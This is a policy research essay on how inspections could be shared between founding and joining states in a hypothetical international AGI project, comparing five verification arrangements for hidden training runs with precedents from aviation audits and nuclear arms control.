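Chow and Levin expected accusations from friendly countries to do more damage, but approval fell by 21 points when Russia made the accusation and by 22 when Germany did. Both falls are relative to people who read that the country had made no comment. In their analysis, almost a third of the fall came from people no longer believing that the American criticism reflected a genuine commitment to democracy or human rights.

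A second experiment, with 3,200 adults in January 2022, tested replies from the American government. In the refugee story, mentioning America's wider record of helping refugees reduced the loss of approval by 8 points, and admitting fault while pointing to steps already taken to put things right reduced it by 11. In the election story, none of the replies worked, including the claim that the United States had interfered abroad only to promote democracy.

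A complaint about one-sided inspections would fall into the most damaging category because it would concern the same conduct, it would be current, and anyone could confirm it by reading the treaty. Founders would probably reply that they were trustworthy democracies, but a similar reply failed in the election story. They could avoid the problem by accepting inspections, which would make the accusation false.

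Still, a 10-point drop in support for sanctions might not stop a determined president. The experiments measured what people thought right after reading a short story, without the weeks of argument that would surround a real violation. They also tested only Americans, so they can't show how Indian or Brazilian voters would feel about joining a project on unequal terms.

Accusing founders of hypocrisy might not make their voters more supportive of inspections. *Catching flies with vinegar or honey?* reports an experiment in which praise from other countries increased people's support for joining a hypothetical ban on explosive weapons, but shaming did not. A new member that wanted to inspect American data centres might get further by praising the first company to allow inspectors into one.

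Unequal checks may bother officials less than they bother voters. Millar (2024), in *Limitations of hypocrisy as a strategy of critique in international politics*, observes that international relations theorists typically treat hypocrisy as a functional, even valuable, part of how states behave. A government that shares this view could regard double standards in an AGI project as normal and decide whether to join on other grounds.

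### Surveys on AI agreements

Recent surveys suggest that many people support international rules for AI, though support is weaker in the two countries that matter most. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Participants compared pairs of hypothetical proposals that differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, put governments or companies in charge, and set national or international rules. Proposals that put safety first had a 12-point advantage over those that put innovation first, about four times the advantage of international over national rules.

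Survey respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national ones, and Americans had no clear preference. International rules therefore had more support in several possible entrants than in the United States, the leading founder, or China, the most important entrant. But "international" in this survey could mean anything from shared guidelines to inspectors with cameras, and people who like the guidelines may object to the inspectors.

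Americans sound more favourable when asked about a specific treaty. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a survey of 1,202 adults who first read arguments on both sides. Majorities found the arguments against a ban on lethal autonomous weapons convincing, including the argument that restraint by the United States and its allies could give their enemies the upper hand. Even so, 74% wanted the United States to work for a treaty banning these weapons and for an international agency to enforce it, down from 81% in 2024. Support was almost the same among Republicans and Democrats. Of these results, this one is the most relevant to reciprocity because the treaty would restrict the United States itself, although the question did not specify what the agency could inspect.

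National rivalry doesn't seem to rule out support for shared oversight. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) found that Americans rated their country's dominance in AI as very important but still preferred multinational and public-private forms of governance. Rivalry does affect whom people trust to govern, according to *Public Trust in Global AI Governance* (Li, 2026). Americans who support inspections might therefore change their minds if they learned that some inspectors were Chinese.

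None of these surveys asked people to choose between a project that inspects every member and one that inspects only those that join later, so the claim that voters would reject a one-sided AGI project is a guess. Researchers could test it with a design like Lundgren and Tallberg's by also varying whether the founders host inspectors.

Even a clear answer from voters would be only weak evidence of which governments would join. Davis and Wilf, in *Joining the Club*, studied how long countries took to apply to the world trade system and then to get in. They concluded that political ties mattered more than the trade policy gains expected from membership. If accession to an AGI project worked the same way, a close American ally might accept one-sided checks that its voters disliked, and a rival might refuse reciprocal checks that its voters would have welcomed. The ally's government could still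 lose votes over its decision at the next election. Public opinion would have much less influence in China, where the leadership doesn't face an election.

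## Arrangements between full reciprocity and none

A founder that rejects the inspections it demands of new members could still accept some checks. Its duties could depend on how many chips it has, or it could open everything except a few listed sites. Checks on founders could begin later than checks on new members, a technical secretariat could keep the inspection details to itself, or every member could receive the same number of visits. A hypothetical coalition with 10 million H100s makes these five arrangements easier to compare.

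| Member | Chips | Share | Data centres | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP using every chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading founder | 7,000,000 | 70% | 140 | 4 days |
| Second founder | 700,000 | 7% | 14 | 41 days |
| Smallest founder | 50,000 | 0.5% | 1 | 19 months |
| Friendly entrant | 250,000 | 2.5% | 5 | 116 days |
| Rival entrant | 2,000,000 | 20% | 40 | 14 days |

Suppose the treaty bans runs of 10^27 FLOP outside the project, and a member hides one in two of its declared data centres. With 100,000 chips, the run takes about 290 days. The project can afford 50 inspections a year, enough for a quarter of all sites. Inspectors choose sites at random within each country, make all their visits while the run is under way and always recognise it. If they visit n of a member's N data centres, their chance of finding the run is

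1 − [(N − n)(N − n − 1)] / [N(N − 1)]

These assumptions are generous to the inspectors. They also leave out undeclared data centres, which the project would have to look for separately under all five arrangements.

### Duties that depend on chips

The simplest rule applies to every state regardless of when it joined. Any member with at least 79,000 chips, enough to finish a banned run in a year, accepts full inspections. Members with fewer only declare their chips and let the project track them. Teams from the other members carry out the inspections, and every member reads the reports.

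In the invented coalition, the smallest founder is below the threshold and both entrants are above it. If the project divides its 50 visits roughly in proportion to each member's number of sites, 35 go to the leading founder, ten to the rival, four to the second founder and one to the friendly entrant. Inspectors then have a 44% chance of finding a hidden run by the leading founder and the same chance of finding one by the rival, so this arrangement counts as full reciprocity.

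This arrangement would burden the leading founder most. Foreign inspectors would visit it about every ten days and could choose to inspect a military site. It might also resent the smallest founder, which would vote on inspection rules despite being hardly affected by them.

Founders could not easily rig the threshold, since any threshold high enough to exempt the leading founder would exempt everyone else too. They could more easily rig which chips count, for example by excluding military clusters. A state could also keep chips abroad or leave them out of its declaration. Two members with 75,000 chips each could avoid inspection and finish a run together in a little over six months. The treaty should therefore count every chip a state owns, hosts or rents, even if two states count the same one, and add together the chips of members that train jointly.

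An advantage of this rule is that nobody has to negotiate over when an entrant should move to stricter checks. Inspections of the friendly entrant would stop if it sold most of its chips, and inspections of the smallest founder would begin if it bought 30,000 more.

### A binding offer with a short list of exclusions

Under their voluntary offers, the nuclear-weapon states each decided which facilities to open to inspection and which to withdraw. A binding version would exempt only the data centres on an agreed list, and a government could add a site only by removing another. Mixed teams would inspect the rest, as under the previous arrangement.

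How well this arrangement works depends almost entirely on how the treaty limits the list. If each member could exclude two data centres, the leading founder could put its entire secret run in them, where inspectors would have no chance of finding it. A limit of 1% of each member's chips would give the leading founder 70,000 exempt chips, enough to finish the run in about 14 months. The rival would have 20,000 and need about four years. The limit should therefore be the same number of chips for every member. With 25,000 exempt chips, any member would need more than three years to finish the run.

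Even then, three founders that trusted one another could connect their exempt sites, giving them 75,000 chips together, and finish in about 13 months. To prevent this, inspectors could check that exempt sites have no fast links to the outside, or the treaty could set each member's limit lower.

Metering an exempt building's power supply, as suggested earlier for military halls, could enforce the limit. The meter would have to stay in place, because the owner could add chips after a single reading.

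The leading founder would keep inspectors out of its most sensitive work, but it would have to tell a rival where that work takes place. In return, entrants would have a 44% chance of catching a run at the open sites and good reason to think that the exempt sites were too small to host one.

### One-sided checks with an end date

Founders might ask for a three-year transition in which inspectors visit only the entrants, with everyone facing the same inspections from the fourth year. Inspectors could make 50 visits a year, enough to check each of the entrants' 45 data centres annually. Meanwhile, the leading founder could finish three secret runs, one after another, before its first inspection.

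Civil aviation has made a similar move from one-sided to universal checks, though without a date set in advance. In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel near New York and crashed, killing 73 of the 158 people on board. Almond's *After the Max* describes how congressional hearings followed and how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, then began to assess other countries' regulators under a programme it announced in August 1992. The FAA checks whether a government can make its airlines meet the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. If it cannot, its airlines may lose access to the American market.

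Nine of the first 15 countries the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) visited lacked adequate oversight, according to the summary of *Aviation Safety* (1992), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. The US government refused new airline applications from those nine countries but let their existing airlines keep flying. The GAO told Congress that by October 1994 the FAA had assessed 30 foreign regulators and the government had published the results. The programme gave the other countries no matching right to assess the FAA.

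ICAO began its own assessments in the mid-1990s, but only of states that volunteered. It carried out 67 in two years and found problems worldwide, according to ICAO's *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits*. In 1997 a conference of aviation regulators recommended mandatory audits, and in autumn 1998 ICAO's Assembly endorsed them for all 185 member states. Warwick described them at the time as ICAO's first "enforcement" powers. The audits began on 1 January 1999, just over six years after the FAA announced its programme.

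The order of events suggests that the American programme led to the universal one, but the evidence is thin. Almond writes that ICAO developed its audits "following the FAA's model". ICAO's own account doesn't mention the FAA. It attributes the change first to states' concern that ICAO could not tell whether members were meeting their obligations, and then to the results of the voluntary assessments. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, which covers 2022 to 2024, instead cites rising accidents in the late 1980s and 1990s. All of these could have contributed. An international agency also has diplomatic reasons not to credit one member's unilateral programme.

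Universal audits did not replace the one-sided ones either. In FAA (2000), a notice about the American programme, the agency said it would keep assessing foreign regulators and might use information from ICAO. In *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024), the FAA suspended changes it had made in 2022 but left its 2013 policy active. Foreign regulators therefore still face both sets of checks, while the American regulator faces only ICAO's. Entrants to a joint AGI project should make sure their treaty both starts the universal checks and ends the special ones.

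The results of ICAO's audits are encouraging, but it is hard to tell how much the audits themselves contributed. Across 159 states, the average share of audit questions answered satisfactorily rose from about 62% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. When ICAO re-audited a state, the score rose in 50 cases, by an average of 21 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15. ICAO takes this as a sign that audits help, but there is no comparison with states it did not audit. It credits the long fall in fatal accidents to the audits together with better technology and other safety measures.

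A fixed date for inspecting founders is only useful to entrants if inspections then begin automatically. If founders had to vote for their own inspections in the third year, they could postpone the vote. Even with an automatic start, they could finish a secret training run just before the date. The treaty could discourage this by requiring founders to seal their training records from the first day. Inspectors might then discover an early run, though perhaps too late to help entrants.

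The transition could also end with no checks on anyone. That would suit a probation period in which entrants had to prove only that they could run a competent regulator. Ending all checks makes little sense for a lasting ban on large training runs, since nobody could verify the ban after the third year. The EU kept checks in place when it went from special reports on Bulgaria and Romania to annual reports on every member.

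### A secretariat that reports only its findings

Alternatively, the technical secretariat could inspect every member and report only verdicts, so that one organisation, rather than four governments, would see the leading founder's secrets. Inspectors would not need to exempt any sites. If they divided their visits in the same way as under duties that depend on chips, they would have the same 44% chance of finding that founder's secret run.

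Entrants would learn less than this figure suggests, because a discovery helps them only if the secretariat reports it. Suppose the friendly entrant thinks there is a 90% chance that the secretariat would report a violation by the leading founder, while the rival puts it at 30%. The friendly entrant would then expect about a 40% chance of hearing about a secret run. The rival would expect only a 13% chance, which is close to nominal reciprocity.

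The leading founder could try to influence the secretariat without obstructing a visit, by choosing its director, cutting its budget or lending it loyal staff. If the founder did refuse a visit, the secretariat might have nothing to report. ICAO addresses a similar problem by requiring members to reply to its formal requests for information, and it can record a finding against a state that answers late or incompletely. An AGI secretariat could likewise have a third verdict, "unable to determine", and be required to issue it within days of a refusal.

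ICAO has also gradually let more states read the results. In 1997 only the assessed state saw them. From 1999 every member could read a summary, and from 2004 the whole report. After 2007 ICAO also began telling all members at once about the most serious unresolved problems. In ICAO's experience, states fixed problems faster when the results were more transparent. But an aviation report might reveal that a country has too few inspectors, which is embarrassing but far less sensitive than how to train a frontier model. ICAO itself kept its separate audits of airport and airline security confidential for years.

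A joint AGI project could follow ICAO's practice of tying disclosure to the seriousness of a problem. Members would receive only a verdict while a state was complying, but if inspectors found a violation, they would have to release enough evidence for the other members to judge it.

In other respects, ICAO's audits are a poor model. ICAO audits governments, not airlines, so an AI equivalent would check whether the leading founder had a good regulator, but not what its companies were training. The audits can also be far apart. ICAO audited its most important member, the United States, in 2007, when the country scored 91%, and then not until July 2024, according to a presentation on the second audit published by ICAO. American officials began preparing 18 months ahead and held mock audits. With 18 months' notice, a founder could complete the secret run in the example and return the chips to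 ordinary use months before the audit.

### Equal quotas, with a right to extra visits

Under equal quotas, each of the five members receives ten inspections a year, and teams from the other members choose the sites. The smallest founder's only data centre would receive all ten of its visits, while inspectors would have a 14% chance of finding the leading founder's hidden run, compared with 44% for the rival's, 93% for the second founder's and 100% for the friendly entrant's.

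The best-known quotas come from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987. According to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001), each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five. By June 1994 each had made 105, its full allowance up to that date. But each side also received other inspections, and their number depended partly on how much it had that the treaty covered. The inspection numbers below come from the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994).

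| | United States | Soviet Union and successor states |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles destroyed | 846 | 1,846 |
| Declared facilities | 31 | 133 |
| Quota inspections received | 105 | 105 |
| Baseline inspections, to check the first declarations | 34 | 117 |
| Inspections of missiles being destroyed | 109 | 137 |
| Close-out inspections, after a facility had stopped its missile work | 27 | 100 |

The Soviet side destroyed more than twice as many missiles and received many more inspections. Over all 13 years, the State Department counts 851 inspections by the United States and 540 by the Soviet Union and its successors. (The On-Site Inspection Agency had already counted 554 Soviet and Russian inspections by 1994, including those for continuous monitoring, so the two sources evidently use different methods.)

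Quotas alone would have given the two sides very unequal evidence. The 105 quota visits come to 3.4 per declared American facility and 0.8 per Soviet one. The other inspections helped correct this, especially the baseline inspections, in which each side checked the other's declared facilities during the first 90 days. A joint AGI project could likewise inspect all 200 data centres once before the quotas began. That would show how many chips were there at the start, though the quotas would still give entrants a poor chance of catching later violations by the leading founder.

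The INF Treaty was easier to verify in one respect, because a single banned missile was a violation, whereas chips have many permitted uses. The treaty also had only two parties at first, but many of the missiles were in other countries, and *Implementing the INF-Treaty* explains that inspections there needed the host countries' consent. If the leading founder kept some of its chips in the second founder's territory, entrants would want the second founder's consent to inspections written into the treaty from the start.

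### Three inspections or seven

Negotiators would still have to set the quota. The gap between three and seven in the nuclear test ban talks followed years of bargaining. In August 1960 the Soviet Union proposed three on-site inspections a year and the United States suggested 20, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. The Soviet government withdrew its offer in November 1961, saying the West wanted to send in "NATO spies".

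The United States kept lowering the number of inspections it asked for. Kennedy wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that the United States had gone from between 12 and 20 inspections to between eight and ten, and that he had hoped the Soviet Union would make an equivalent move from its own two or three. By April 1963 the two sides were deadlocked, with the United States asking for seven and the Soviet Union offering three. That month the American and British ambassadors reportedly offered Khrushchev 30 inspections spread over seven years, or just over four a year, according to Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*.

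Advances in seismology could explain part of the fall in the number of inspections the United States demanded. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued in March 1963 that these advances made the American demand look unwarranted. But Kennedy presented his reduction as a concession for the Soviet Union to match, which has little to do with seismology. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* also records that his administration could not agree on how many inspections it needed.

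The difference between the Soviet number of three inspections and the American number of seven mattered less than it seemed. Suppose, for example, that instruments detect 70 unexplained tremors in a year and one is a secret test. Three inspections would have about a 4% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 10% chance. If better instruments reduced the unexplained tremors to 20, three inspections would have a 15% chance, which is higher than the chance with seven inspections and the old instruments.

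The same is true of extra visits to data centres. Suppose the rival may demand five visits to the leading founder's sites each year on top of the quota. If the sites were chosen at random, those five visits would have only a 7% chance of finding the secret run. If satellite images or a whistleblower narrowed the search to 20 sites, including the two used for the run, the chance would be 45%.

The reported offer of April 1963 suggests another improvement. If the leading founder had to accept 70 visits over seven years instead of ten every year, the other members could save some for years when they were suspicious. Using 35 in one year would raise their chance of finding the run from 14% to 44%. They would have fewer left for other years, but the leading founder would not know in advance which years those were.

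A rival could use extra visits to spy, and the leading founder could argue about each request until the run was over. Members might also be too cautious to use them, since no state had used the similar right in the Chemical Weapons Convention by 2025. It would probably help if each member had a few extra visits a year that it could use without accusing anyone or explaining its choice, and if the host had to admit inspectors within a day or two.

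### The five arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Chance of finding the leading founder's run | Chance of finding the rival's run | Main cost to the leading founder | Likely evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties that depend on chips | 44% | 44% | A rival's inspectors at any site | Keeping chips abroad or undeclared |
| Binding offer with exclusions | 44% at open sites, none at exempt ones | 44% at open sites, none at exempt ones | Revealing where its most sensitive work is | Moving chips into exempt sites |
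| One-sided checks for three years, then universal | None, then 44% | 100%, then 44% | Little until the fourth year | Finishing a run early or postponing the date |
| Secretariat that reports only findings | 44%, but less if entrants doubt its reports | 44% | One organisation holds its secrets | Influencing staff, budget or director |
| Equal quotas with extra visits | 14%, plus 45% from five well-aimed extra visits | 44%, plus any extra visits | Disputes over extra visits | Spreading chips over more sites or delaying visits |

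(The percentages for extra visits assume the tip described above, and inspectors could not simply add them to the quota figures because both kinds of visit might find the same run.)

If the rival is in the coalition, the binding offer is probably the best of the five arrangements, provided that the limit on exempt chips is low and inspectors can enforce it. Duties that depend only on chips would require the leading founder to open its military clusters to a rival, which it is unlikely to do. The rival is unlikely to stop its own training on the word of a secretariat it distrusts, and three years without checks on founders would reassure it even less. Equal quotas would give the rival too little evidence unless it also had good intelligence. The binding offer lets the rival send its own people to nearly all of the leading founder's sites but keeps them out of the most sensitive ones.

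This conclusion depends on the rival's distrust of the secretariat. If the rival trusted it as much as the friendly entrant does, the secretariat would be the better choice, since no site would need an exemption. The leading founder would also have to believe that the rival had no spies on the secretariat's staff.

### Without the rival

If the rival does not join, the leading founder holds 87.5% of the coalition's 8 million chips. One-sided checks would then cover only the friendly entrant, which holds about 3%.

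The secretariat becomes the best choice. The friendly entrant already trusts it, and the smaller founders, which are the leading founder's allies, probably would too. If inspectors still visit a quarter of the sites, these members have about a 40% chance of hearing about a secret run. Sharing full reports would raise that to 44% but also create more chances for leaks. The binding offer also looks worse than before, because its exclusions mainly protected the leading founder from the rival's inspectors. Without those inspectors, the secretariat could visit the military clusters too.

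But the leading founder would have less reason to accept any of this. If the rival were a member, the founder could trade access to its own data centres for access to the rival's 40. Without the rival, it would give the same access but could inspect only three friends with a million chips between them, while the rival kept 2 million chips outside the project and could finish a run in about two weeks. The smaller members would need something else to bargain with. A member that made chip-making machines or memory that the leading founder could not easily replace could supply them only on condition of inspections.
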